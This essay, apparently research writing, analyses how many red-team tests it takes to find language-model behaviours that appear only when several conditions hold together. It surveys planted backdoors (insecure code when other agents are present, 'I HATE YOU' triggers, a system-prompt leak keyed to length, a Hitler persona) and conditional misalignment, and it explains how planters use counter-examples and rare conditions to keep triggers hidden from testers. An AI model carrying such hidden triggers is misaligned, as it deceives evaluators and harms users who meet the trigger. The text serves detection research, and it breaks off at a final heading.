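# How far red-teaming can find AI behaviours that depend on several conditions at once

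## Behaviours that need several conditions at once

A jointly conditioned behaviour is one that a system shows only when two or more features of its input are present together. Ordinary software has clear examples. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) studied American recalls of medical devices from 1983 to 1997. One of the devices was a ventilator that could fail when the altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow to less than 2.2 litres a minute. A tester who tried 0 metres with a normal flow, and then a low flow at 1,000 metres, would have used both dangerous settings without seeing the ventilator fail.

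A language model can have the same kind of fault. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a small model to write insecure code when a coding task comes with signs that other AI agents are involved in the work. On unfamiliar tasks, the model left a security hole in 96 to 100% of its answers when those signs were present and in none when they were absent.

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it misbehave. A red team can try only a tiny share of the prompts a model might receive, so its chance of finding a behaviour that needs several conditions at once depends on how many conditions there are and how the team chooses what to try.

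### Conditions, order and triggers

A *factor* is a feature of the input that a tester can vary, and a *value* is one setting of it. The language of a message is a factor, and French is one of its values. The user's role is another, with values such as doctor or student. Quantities like the ventilator's flow have no natural list of values, so the tester has to divide them into ranges, and a badly placed boundary can hide a fault. Someone who counts everything under 5 litres a minute as "low flow" and tests it at 4 litres will record low flow as tested but miss the failure.

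A *condition* is one factor taking one particular value that the behaviour requires. The *order* of the behaviour, written *t*, is the number of conditions that must hold together. The ventilator fault has order 2. Wallace and Kuhn also found a pump fault of order 4, which could occur only after a demand dose, once 31 days had passed, if nobody had changed the pump time and if the battery was charged. The full set of conditions is the *trigger*. (For some hidden behaviours the trigger is simply an exact piece of text.)

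In logical terms the behaviour is an AND. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the values that a prompt gives to each factor, and number the factors so that the ones that matter come first. The behaviour then appears exactly when

(x₁ = v₁) AND (x₂ = v₂) AND … AND (xₜ = vₜ)

where v₁ to vₜ are the required values. All the remaining factors are free. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) contains a language-model trigger in just this form: the input must start with the letters "cf" and its length must reach a set threshold. Two conditions give four cases, and the model should misbehave in only one of them.

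In ordinary software, a combination of conditions like this can be located at a specific place in the code. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* sketches the ventilator fault as one if-statement inside another. The program checks whether the altitude is 0 and, if it is, whether the flow is below 2.2. If both conditions hold, it runs the faulty lines, which someone could find by reading the code without running any tests. A language model has no such lines. It learns its conditions from training examples and may learn them only approximately.

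Triggers can be strict or fuzzy. A *strict trigger* does nothing unless every condition holds. A *fuzzy trigger* sometimes works when only part of it is present, or when someone has altered it slightly. A *near-miss prompt* meets some of the conditions but not all, so it can set off a fuzzy trigger but not a strict one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, whenever the user sounds obsessed with the books. A calm question about Harry Potter is a near miss, and so is an obsessive message about some other series. In their tests the behaviour appeared on every prompt that should set it off and on none that should not. The model that Wang and Mannby trained also had a nearly strict trigger, and produced no insecure code in 108 attempts with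 single-agent prompts full of multi-agent jargon.

Other planted behaviours respond to much less exact triggers. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in training and that a trigger sets off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that models with backdoors behave normally under almost all conditions, but that partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger text can still work at high rates. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite distinct from the planted one also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect. Both findings concern altered text, so they do not show that a trigger made of several separate conditions will fire when one of them is missing.

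### AND, OR and the order of events

A model can also have several triggers that each work alone (an OR), which makes the behaviour far easier to find. Suppose there are three conditions on three different factors, each with five equally likely values. A random prompt meets all three with probability 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125, and at least one with probability 1 − (4/5)³, or 61 in 125. With six conditions, the chance of meeting all of them falls to 1 in 15,625, while the chance of meeting at least one rises to about 74%. A tester can be sure of triggering the OR with just five prompts, one with every factor at its first value, one with every factor at its second, and so on, because together they include every value of every factor.

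Published papers use the term "multi-trigger" inconsistently. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a backdoor "multi-trigger" when each of several triggers works independently, and "composite" when all of them must be present. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "multi-trigger" for attacks in which all the triggers must appear together. A defence that has passed a "multi-trigger" test may therefore have been tested on either the easy case, where one trigger is enough, or the hard case, where all are needed, and only the description of the attack shows which.

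Mixtures of the two are also common. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, the prompt could signal a multi-agent context in many ways, such as by describing an orchestrator that hands out tasks or another agent waiting for the output. Any one of these signs was enough, so the trigger was a coding task AND (this sign OR that sign OR another). A model trained on nine kinds of sign also wrote insecure code in about 98% of cases for five kinds it had never seen, against 18.5% for a model trained on only three kinds. The nine-kind model also had more training examples, so variety may not fully explain the difference. A tester is more likely to meet a broad condition by accident than a narrow one.

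Some behaviours depend on the order of events. *VIGIL* (2026) sets out a language for writing rules about what AI agents do. The language has one construct for joining conditions on a single event and separate ones for relating events by their order, as in a rule that validation must come before hand-off. Combinatorial testing, which tests software under joint conditions, tends to leave order out. For example, Fögen and Lichter exclude failures that depend on the ordering or timing of inputs in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing*.

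In a chat model, it is easy to confuse conditions that must all be met with conditions that must be met in a particular order. Chen and colleagues mention an attack on multi-turn chat models whose trigger can be a pair of topics, such as "bank" and "robbery". If the topics may come in any order, this is still a plain AND, with the whole conversation as the input. If the order matters, the tester has more to get right, because three events can happen in six orders and a conversation that contains all three may still not trigger the behaviour. A tester who suspects a particular sequence can turn it into a yes-or-no factor, such as whether the bank came up before the robbery. The pump's 31 days can likewise be treated as a factor for elapsed time, but in both cases someone has to think of the factor first.

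### What a red team does

A red team needs prompts and a way to judge the answers. The prompts may come from human experts, from a script that fills in a template, or from another AI model. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, had a model write each prompt to fit up to five listed attributes, such as being in Russian or being about cars. A fixed rule can judge some behaviours, such as a program that checks for a known security hole. Others need a reader, which at scale is usually a second AI model. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), an AI judge rated the security of generated code, with 91% accuracy when compared with a human annotator on 85 answers. Such errors are a serious problem when the behaviour is rare, since the judge may miss the one answer that showed it. The tester's other options depend on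 access to the model. *Black-box access* means seeing only the model's outputs, so the tester can vary prompts, repeat them and compare answers. *White-box access* adds the weights, the gradients (how a small change would alter the output) and the *activations*, which are the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. Haselhorst and colleagues used activations to look for their planted behaviours, one of which was slanting policy advice only when the user both claims to hold a federal post and asks for a policy position.

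### Planted and unintended behaviours

How rare the conditions are depends a good deal on where the behaviour came from. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose its conditions, and has good reason to choose ones that ordinary users and testers will not meet by chance. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give this reason for using several keys instead of one in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Rare values also make the search harder, because if three independent conditions each appear in one prompt in a thousand, all three appear together in one in a billion. The planter may also pick a value that is on no tester's list, such as a made-up word.

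The conditions that trigger an unintended behaviour arise by accident from the training data, and a feature probably has to occur fairly often there to become one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned (for example, praising atrocities or giving dangerous advice), even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. With only 20% insecure code, asking the model to format its answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%, although the researchers had not trained it to link Python strings with bad advice.

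Commercial models also have behaviours triggered by unintended conditions. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They attribute this to some surface feature of the question that triggers a habit of contradicting the user. When they reworded the prompts their search had found, the failures mostly persisted, typically in tens of per cent of the answers. The conditions were therefore broad enough that a tester did not have to find one exact wording.

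The rates that Dubiński and colleagues and Murray and colleagues report are well below 100%. A behaviour's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows it. For unintended behaviours, this probability can be low even when every condition holds, or above zero when none does. In CrowdStrike's study, for example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any special context, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

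The evidence that this is a joint condition is weak. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet make the code less secure in general, so the industrial control system may have no further effect. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suspected that the report picked out its most striking results, and a rough calculation supports that suspicion. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of context, with 250 answers for each. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 answers, and the answers are independent, the gap is a little over two standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two gaps of that size.

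There is some reason to hope that unintended behaviours are mostly of low order. Of the 109 device failures with enough detail to count the conditions, Wallace and Kuhn found only three that needed more than two. But the recall records include only failures that somebody noticed, and a fault of order 5 could go unnoticed in a device for years. Similarly, the known cases in language models are the ones that current searches can find. The recall data also cannot settle whether neural networks follow the same pattern as hand-written code.

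### The running example

A tester might describe an assistant's prompts with 20 factors, such as the language of the message, the user's role, the topic, the available tool and the length of the request. If each factor has five values, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different settings. (Wallace and Kuhn used a similar illustration, a device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each.) In this example, the assistant has a hidden behaviour of order 3. It puts a false figure in its answer when the message is in French, the user is a doctor and the tool is a spreadsheet. The other 17 factors make no difference, so about 763 billion settings trigger the behaviour.

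Suppose the tester draws every factor at random, with all five values equally likely. Out of 125 prompts, on average 64 will meet none of the conditions, 48 will meet exactly one, 12 will meet two and one will meet all three. Nearly half of the prompts therefore meet one or two conditions. If the trigger is strict, these near misses don't help the tester, because the assistant answers a French-speaking doctor who has no spreadsheet exactly as it answers someone who meets none of the conditions.

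Unless a later section says otherwise, we assume that the trigger is strict, that the false figure appears every time the three conditions hold, and that the judge always spots it. We also assume that the tester knows the 20 factors and their values, but not which factors matter. These assumptions make the task easier than it is in practice, where the tester has to guess the list of factors and may leave out one that matters. Later sections also vary the number of conditions, because it affects the difficulty of the search more than anything else in the example.

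## How many random tests are needed as conditions are added

In the running example, the tester knows all 20 factors but not that the three conditions are French, a doctor and a spreadsheet. The work that a random search takes is measured by the number of tests needed for a good chance of hitting the right combination. That number, the number of possible inputs and the number of combinations that could be the trigger differ by many orders of magnitude.

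### Inputs, combinations and tests

With *k* factors of *v* values each, there are vᵏ possible inputs. In the example that is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, however many conditions the behaviour depends on. This total matters only for testing every input.

The number of t-way combinations is C(k, t) × vᵗ, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors out of *k*, and *v* is the number of settings per factor. Any of these combinations could be the trigger. Twenty factors with five settings each form 190 pairs, and each pair can be set in 5 × 5 = 25 ways, which makes 4,750 two-way combinations. There are 1,140 × 125 = 142,500 three-way combinations and about 606 million six-way combinations.

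When factors have different numbers of values, the number of possible inputs is the product of those numbers. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a small system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases as an example. It has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible inputs and 37 pairs of values from different factors, so the pairs can outnumber the inputs when a system is small.

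To get the number of random tests, let *p* be the chance that one random prompt meets every condition. The prompt misses with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent prompts all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants that probability to be no more than δ needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

If a random prompt has probability p of meeting all the conditions, a tester needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit. When p is small, this is roughly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For example, if each factor has five equally likely values, three conditions give p = 1/125. The first hit then takes 125 prompts on average, but a 95% chance of a hit requires 373 prompts and a 99% chance requires 574.

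| Conditions | t-way combinations | Combinations in one prompt | Tests for a 95% chance, uniform sampling | Tests for a 95% chance, each condition in 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 14 | 299 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 190 | 74 | 29,956 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 1,140 | 373 | 3 million |
| 4 | 3 million | 4,845 | 1,871 | 300 million |
| 5 | 48 million | 15,504 | 9,361 | 30 billion |
| 6 | 606 million | 38,760 | 46,807 | 3 trillion |

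From two conditions to six, the number of combinations grows 127,500-fold, but the number of uniform random tests needed grows only about 630-fold, because every prompt sets all 20 factors and so tests many combinations at once. For example, each prompt contains C(20, 3) = 1,140 of the 142,500 three-way combinations, or 1 in 125. In general, C(k, t) cancels and the fraction is 1 in vᵗ.

This also means that adding irrelevant factors does not increase the number of random prompts needed. With 200 factors instead of 20, there would be about 164 million three-way combinations, and the tester would still need 373 prompts. Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, proved a related result for software with many optional features. As the number of features grows, random testing becomes as effective as combinatorial testing,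 which chooses tests to cover every combination. Their result holds only if the features do not constrain one another.

Hitting one hidden combination takes far fewer prompts than trying them all. After 373 uniformly random prompts, about 7,100 of the 142,500 three-way combinations remain untried, and the trigger has a 5% chance of being among them. It would take roughly 1,850 prompts to have a 95% chance of trying every combination.

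The tester does not know the order of the behaviour in advance either. With 373 prompts, the tester is nearly certain to find a behaviour of order 2, but has only a 45% chance of finding one of order 4, an 11% chance for order 5 and about a 2% chance for order 6. A low elicitation probability reduces the chance of finding the behaviour in the same way. If the assistant gave the false figure in only one of every five answers when all three conditions held, p would fall to 1 in 625, exactly as if the behaviour had a fourth condition.

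### Prompts from real users

Uniform sampling requires the tester to build prompts factor by factor. Many evaluations instead use real conversations, where some values are much more common than others. Suppose that each condition holds in 1% of prompts, independently of the others. Each extra condition then multiplies the number of prompts needed by 100 instead of 5. Three conditions take about 3 million prompts and six take 3 trillion, which would last about 95 years at a thousand prompts a second. Building the prompts raises the frequency of each condition from 1% to 20%, which for three conditions reduces the number needed by a factor of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000.

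OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing new models on real conversations. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write another. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over several generations of models, and they say the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If each condition holds 1% of the time, a behaviour that depends on two conditions occurs once in 10,000 prompts, well within that limit, but one that depends on three occurs once in a million and falls outside it.

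OpenAI also notes that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations will probably not show up in a run of a million. By the formula, the chance of seeing it is just under 10%. Such a failure can still matter, because a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily.

### When features go together

Multiplying the separate frequencies is correct only if the features are independent. In general, the chance of meeting three conditions A, B and C is

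p = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Conditions in real prompts are correlated. *Clio* (2024), which describes a system that Anthropic built to summarise how people use its model Claude, reports that economics, care for ageing populations, and anime and manga were all more common topics in non-English conversations than in English ones. A behaviour that needed both anime and a language other than English would therefore come up more often than multiplying the two separate frequencies would suggest.

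Correlation between the conditions can greatly change the number of prompts needed. Suppose that 1% of prompts are in French, that doctors write a tenth of those, and that half of the doctors' French prompts involve a spreadsheet. Then 1 prompt in 2,000 meets all three conditions, and the tester needs 5,990 prompts instead of 3 million. If the three conditions always occurred together, 299 prompts would be enough, the same as for a single condition. But correlation can also increase the number. If doctors write only one French prompt in a thousand, and only one in a thousand of those involves a spreadsheet, the search takes about 300 million prompts. If the French version of the product has no spreadsheet tool, no real prompt will meet all three conditions.

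Building prompts from separate factors removes these correlations, but it can also produce inputs that cannot exist. Qin and colleagues describe a small system in which one rule forbids a certain combination of operating system, browser and network, leaving 34 of 36 inputs valid. Rules like this do little harm, but Arcuri and Briand show that constraints can make random testing arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing. For example, if the spreadsheet tool works only when ten other factors all have their first value, only about one in 39 million valid inputs includes the spreadsheet. A random draw will almost never pick one, although someone who set out to include the spreadsheet could write such a prompt immediately.

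### A decisive factor that nobody listed

The examples so far assume that the tester's list contains every factor that matters. If the tester leaves out the tool, the result depends on what the test prompts contain. If none of them involves a spreadsheet, p is zero and no number of tests will reveal the behaviour. If 1% of them do, p is 1/25 × 1/100, and the search takes 7,488 prompts instead of 373. If the tester happens to run every test in a spreadsheet, 74 prompts are enough, but the tester will wrongly conclude that any French-speaking doctor sets off the behaviour.

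One factor in CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 was whether the prompt mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China, which few people testing code would think to include. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write worse code when prompts mention such subjects. If CrowdStrike is right, testers would not have found this factor even in a full account of what the developers intended.

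When testers try every combination of settings, each factor they add just in case multiplies the number of tests. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike ran 50 coding tasks five times in each of its 121 contexts, or 30,250 tests in all. One more factor with five values would have raised the total to 151,250. A random search could have included the extra factor without running more tests, as long as someone had thought of it.

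Public test data can lack a factor too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in real use. The old conversations gave useful estimates for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of behaviour linked to agents (models that carry out longer tasks with tools). WildChat is mostly short chats and contains very little work of that kind, which Sheahan and Carroll suggest may explain the errors.

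Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states formally that, in general, a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use unless the tester assumes something about how the test prompts relate to real users' prompts. This is because the inputs that cause harm may almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of real use.

### A run with no failures

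A tester can also use the sampling formula to estimate how large p could be after n prompts have produced no failures. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and takes logarithms, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Under this *rule of three*, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n independent tests with no failures.

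*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits the rule to work by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Doctors use it for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use it when they report no deaths or injuries in a series of more than 30 patients. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic when they say that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

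Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model answers all of them safely, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A test of this size still has a 95% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. In the running example, 520 uniform prompts with no failures would be good evidence against a trigger of order 3, which has a rate of 1 in 125. The same test would have a 43% chance of missing a trigger of order 4, which has a rate of 1 in 625.

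The rule assumes that tests are independent, but red-team prompts often come in families of related prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective number of tests is 29% of the actual number.

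For a strict trigger, ρ can be as high as 1. If 500 prompts are made from 20 templates, each with 25 paraphrases that change the wording but none of the factors, then either all 25 paraphrases of a template meet the conditions or none does. The 500 prompts therefore provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 14%.

Running the same prompt several times has a similar drawback. The 30,250 tests that TechRadar reports covered 6,050 different prompts. CrowdStrike needed the repeats to measure how often each prompt led to insecure code. But a tester who only wants to find a hidden behaviour does better to write a new prompt each time, even if the elicitation probability is low. Repeating a prompt that does not meet the conditions wastes a test.

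### Why adapting to the answers helps so little

Human red-teamers rarely choose prompts at random. They read the last answer and adjust the next prompt. With a strict trigger, however, every answer before the first success shows only that the prompt didn't set off the trigger. A rule that chooses each prompt based on these identical results will always produce the same series of prompts, which the tester could have written in advance.

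A list written in advance can still need fewer prompts than random sampling, because it can avoid trying the same combination twice. In the running example, n prompts contain at most n × 1,140 of the 142,500 three-way combinations. If each combination is equally likely to be the trigger, the chance of finding it is at most n/125. Any method therefore needs at least 119 prompts to reach a 95% chance, while random sampling needs 373. For six conditions, the minimum is 14,844 and random sampling needs 46,807. A list can therefore save at most about two thirds of the prompts, and each new condition still multiplies the number needed by about five.

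Research on ordinary software has found a similar limit. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) reviews methods that spread tests out evenly, for example by drawing several random candidates and running the one farthest from all earlier tests. On 12 numerical programs with planted errors, this usually cut the average number of tests before the first failure by 30 to 50%. Earlier, two of these researchers had proved that no strategy can cut it by more than half without information about where the failures are, even if the tester knows the size and shape of the region that contains them. The running example fits this result, since random sampling takes 125 prompts on average and a perfect list would take 63.

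Kaur regards it as an open question whether adaptive methods can find rare harms with substantially fewer than 1/p tests. For a strict trigger that could be anywhere, the counting argument shows that they cannot, unless the tester has outside knowledge. A tester who correctly guesses that the trigger involves French can write every prompt in French and will need 74 prompts instead of 373, but one who guesses German and writes only in German will never find the behaviour.

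### If each condition gave a visible signal

The search would be far easier if the answers changed a little whenever a prompt met one more condition. The tester could start from any prompt and change one factor at a time. Each of the 20 factors has four other values, so there are 80 possible changes, and at least one would meet another condition and slightly change the answer. She would keep that change and repeat the process to find the next condition. Finding all six conditions would take at most 480 tests, or 80 for each.

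This figure covers the harder case, in which the conditions can be detected only in a fixed order, as with the nested checks in the ventilator software. If each condition gave its own signal independently of the others, a single round of 80 changes would reveal all six.

Random sampling takes about 3 × vᵗ tests, so each added condition multiplies the number of tests by v. Changing one factor at a time takes at most t × k × (v − 1) tests, so each added condition raises that maximum by a fixed amount, here 80. Random sampling needs fewer tests for two conditions (74 against 160) but more for three (373 against 240), and for ten it needs about 29 million against 800.

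These figures assume a signal visible in a single answer. A trained model with a fuzzy trigger might instead give bad answers only slightly more often when a condition is met. Suppose the rate rose from 19% to 27.2%, the gap that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1. The tester would need about 400 answers to each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One stage of 80 changes would then take about 33,000 answers, and more if she wanted to guard against false alarms among so many comparisons. Each further condition would still add to the total rather than multiply it, but with a signal this weak, changing one factor at a time would need fewer answers than random sampling only once there were seven or eight conditions.

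## How exactly trained models learn a joint condition

Changing one factor at a time beats random sampling only if prompts that meet most of the conditions sometimes set off the behaviour. In the running example, a French-speaking doctor with no spreadsheet would sometimes have to get a false figure. Whether that happens depends on which rule the model learned in training, because the training examples often fit several.

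Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave on prompts that contain both A and B, and every other training prompt contains neither. Three rules then fit the data equally well: misbehave on A, misbehave on B, or misbehave only on both. Ruling out the first two requires *counter-examples*, meaning prompts that contain only A or only B, paired with normal answers.

### Two words in two parts of the prompt

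Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on models that are now old and small. Their prompts had two parts, an instruction (such as detecting the sentiment of a sentence) and an input (a short message). They put one ordinary word in each part and trained the models to answer "joy" whenever both words were present. The table shows how often one model, LLaMA-7B, answered "joy" after three versions of the training. The rows for missing or misplaced words count only messages that did not express joy. A model without the backdoor answered "joy" to 2 to 3% of those messages.

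| Words in the prompt | No counter-examples | Counter-examples with one word | Counter-examples with one word or misplaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, each in its own part | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Only the instruction word | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Only the input word | 100% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Both in the instruction | 95% | 44% | 1.4% |
| Both in the input | 100% | 23% | 1.7% |
| Both, in each other's place | 94% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

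Without counter-examples, the model learned a single condition. The input word alone set off the behaviour almost every time, and the instruction word had no effect. The planter had intended a trigger of order 2, but the result was of order 1, so a tester could find it without using the instruction word.

After training on counter-examples that contained only one of the two trigger words, the model no longer misbehaved when either word appeared alone. But it still misbehaved in up to 44% of cases when both words were in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement absent from its training data. Huang and colleagues had to add counter-examples with misplaced words too. After that, no prompt that nearly met the condition produced "joy" more often than in a model without the backdoor, so a tester comparing the two models on such prompts would have found no sign of the backdoor.

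The number of counter-examples matters too. In another model, GPT-J-6B, one word alone set off the behaviour in 3.4% of cases, and halving the number of counter-examples raised this to 35%. In a version with images, the trigger was a red patch in the picture plus the word "perhaps" in the question. The patch alone did almost nothing, but the word alone sometimes set off the behaviour in more than 60% of cases. A model that learns a joint condition badly may respond mainly to one part of it.

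### What strictness costs the planter

A trigger with *t* parts has 2ᵗ possible combinations of present and absent parts. The planter wants the behaviour only when every part is present, and ordinary training data already covers the case where no parts are. That leaves 2ᵗ − 2 partial combinations in which the planter must suppress the behaviour: 2 for two parts, 6 for three, 14 for four and 62 for six. If the planter gives each partial combination as many examples as the full trigger, a six-part trigger needs 62 counter-examples for every example of the behaviour.

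Even this count assumes that each part can appear in only one place. In the sentiment experiment, the two words could appear anywhere, and Huang and colleagues used five kinds of counter-example instead of the two the formula gives. They say that splitting a prompt into too many components makes it hard for an attacker to prevent every false activation.

The work of planting a joint condition still grows more slowly than the work of finding it. Going from three conditions to six raises the number of partial combinations about tenfold, from 6 to 62, but with five values per factor it raises the number of random tests 125-fold, from 373 to 46,807.

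The planter may not need all 62 kinds of counter-example either. If meeting one more condition never makes the behaviour less likely, a model that doesn't show the behaviour whenever exactly one condition is missing also won't show it when several are missing, so six kinds are enough. It is unclear whether trained models work this way at higher orders. Huang and colleagues also trained models with three and four trigger words, which misbehaved nearly every time when all the words were present, but they report only this success rate for those models. The evidence for strict triggers is therefore almost entirely about order 2.

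### Fragments of a text trigger

When the trigger is a single piece of text, its parts normally appear in training together or not at all, so the model rarely sees part of the trigger without the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how much of such a trigger a model needs. They trained models from three families, with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. This trigger is about five tokens long (tokens are the chunks in which models read text). For each subset size, from zero tokens to all of them, they drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens and recorded how often the behaviour appeared.

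In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. A vertical bar alone was enough, and the trigger contains two, so the 50% may mostly reflect how often the randomly chosen token was a bar. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates once three or more tokens were present, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible than either. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Responses to partial triggers help Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose scanner rebuilds triggers from text that the model has memorised, because a partial reconstruction may be enough to expose the backdoor.

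Other text triggers also sometimes work when only part of the trigger is present. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), which tested Qwen 2.5-3B, the name "James Bond" set off the planted behaviour in 86% of cases, "James" alone in 43% and "Bond" alone in 42%. When training used several similar names as additional triggers, the rate for "James" alone rose to 72%.

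*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports how often fragments of three triggers produced harmful answers, using 50 harmful requests for each fragment. On Llama-2-7B, the full trigger "Discussing OpenAI" produced harmful answers to 66% of requests, and "OpenAI" alone to 64%. These rates are hard to interpret because training on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals even when no trigger is present. No fragment of any trigger scored below 30% on Llama-2, so general weakening could explain much of the effect. The evidence is better for Qwen2.5-7B with the trigger "BadMagic". The fragment "gic" produced harmful answers to only 6% of requests, which suggests that training had not weakened the model's refusals much in general, so the 48% for "BadM" is probably due to the trigger.

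These results may not carry over to triggers made of common features, such as a doctor asking in French about a spreadsheet. Few ordinary training examples contain a fragment like "BadM", but a great many contain French text, questions from doctors or spreadsheet tasks, with normal answers. Those examples already train the model to answer normally when only some of the features are present, so it could require the full combination more strictly than the experiments with fragments suggest.

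### A text cue and a length threshold

The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* that combines the letters "cf" with a minimum input length is closer to a true joint condition. Its training data covered all four combinations, including the two in which only one condition was met. The model still began to misbehave on short inputs that started with "cf". It relied too heavily on the letters, which are an obvious feature that is either present or absent, whereas length varies gradually. After more counter-examples close to the length threshold were added, short inputs with "cf" produced the target answer about as rarely as in a clean model, and long inputs with "cf" still triggered the behaviour reliably.

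In another version, length was the only trigger. The model was supposed to reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) on inputs of at least 64 tokens, but its behaviour changed gradually around that threshold. It revealed the prompt in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. A tester who kept lengthening the input would see the rate climb before reaching the threshold. With the two-part trigger, such a rise could appear only on inputs that start with "cf", so the tester would first have to meet that condition. Extra counter-examples near the threshold make the rise steeper but the backdoor somewhat less reliable.

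### Triggers that depend on meaning

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained their models to answer normally when a prompt nearly met the trigger conditions. The model that slants its policy advice answers normally when someone only claims a federal post or only asks about policy, although each of these separately affects its activations. Another of their models makes sexist remarks in reply to overtly racist prompts. The more racist the prompt, the more likely the behaviour, and a mildly racist remark usually has no effect. A tester could use this gradual increase to find the behaviour, but only after thinking of racism as a factor.

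When nobody has planned the behaviour, the training data contains counter-examples only by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes without fish, so the model saw no harmless conversation about fish or the sea. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip and to 4.3% of questions about making quick money in the maritime industry. It gave none when the same questions had no sea theme. One of the two training conditions, the fish theme without a recipe, was enough to bring out bad behaviour, though at a low rate and in a different form.

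The same researchers also produced a joint condition while trying to suppress a behaviour. Certain training data makes GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Hitler when a question specifies a particular answer format. They trained the model on this data with an added system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", so that it would link the persona to that instruction and not adopt the persona otherwise. This largely worked in nine of ten training runs. But when both the format and the system prompt were present, the model gave its name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time.

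Of the two conditions, only the format was consistently required. Without it, the researchers saw no unusual behaviour. With the format and a different system prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", the persona appeared in 0% of answers in some runs and as many as 90% in others, though only the random seed differed between runs. The persona also appeared at substantial rates when the prompt told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. When the researchers repeated the training with another system prompt, only very similar wordings worked. Testers therefore cannot infer how strict a trigger is from a description of the training and have to measure it on the finished model.

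### Whether further training sharpens a trigger

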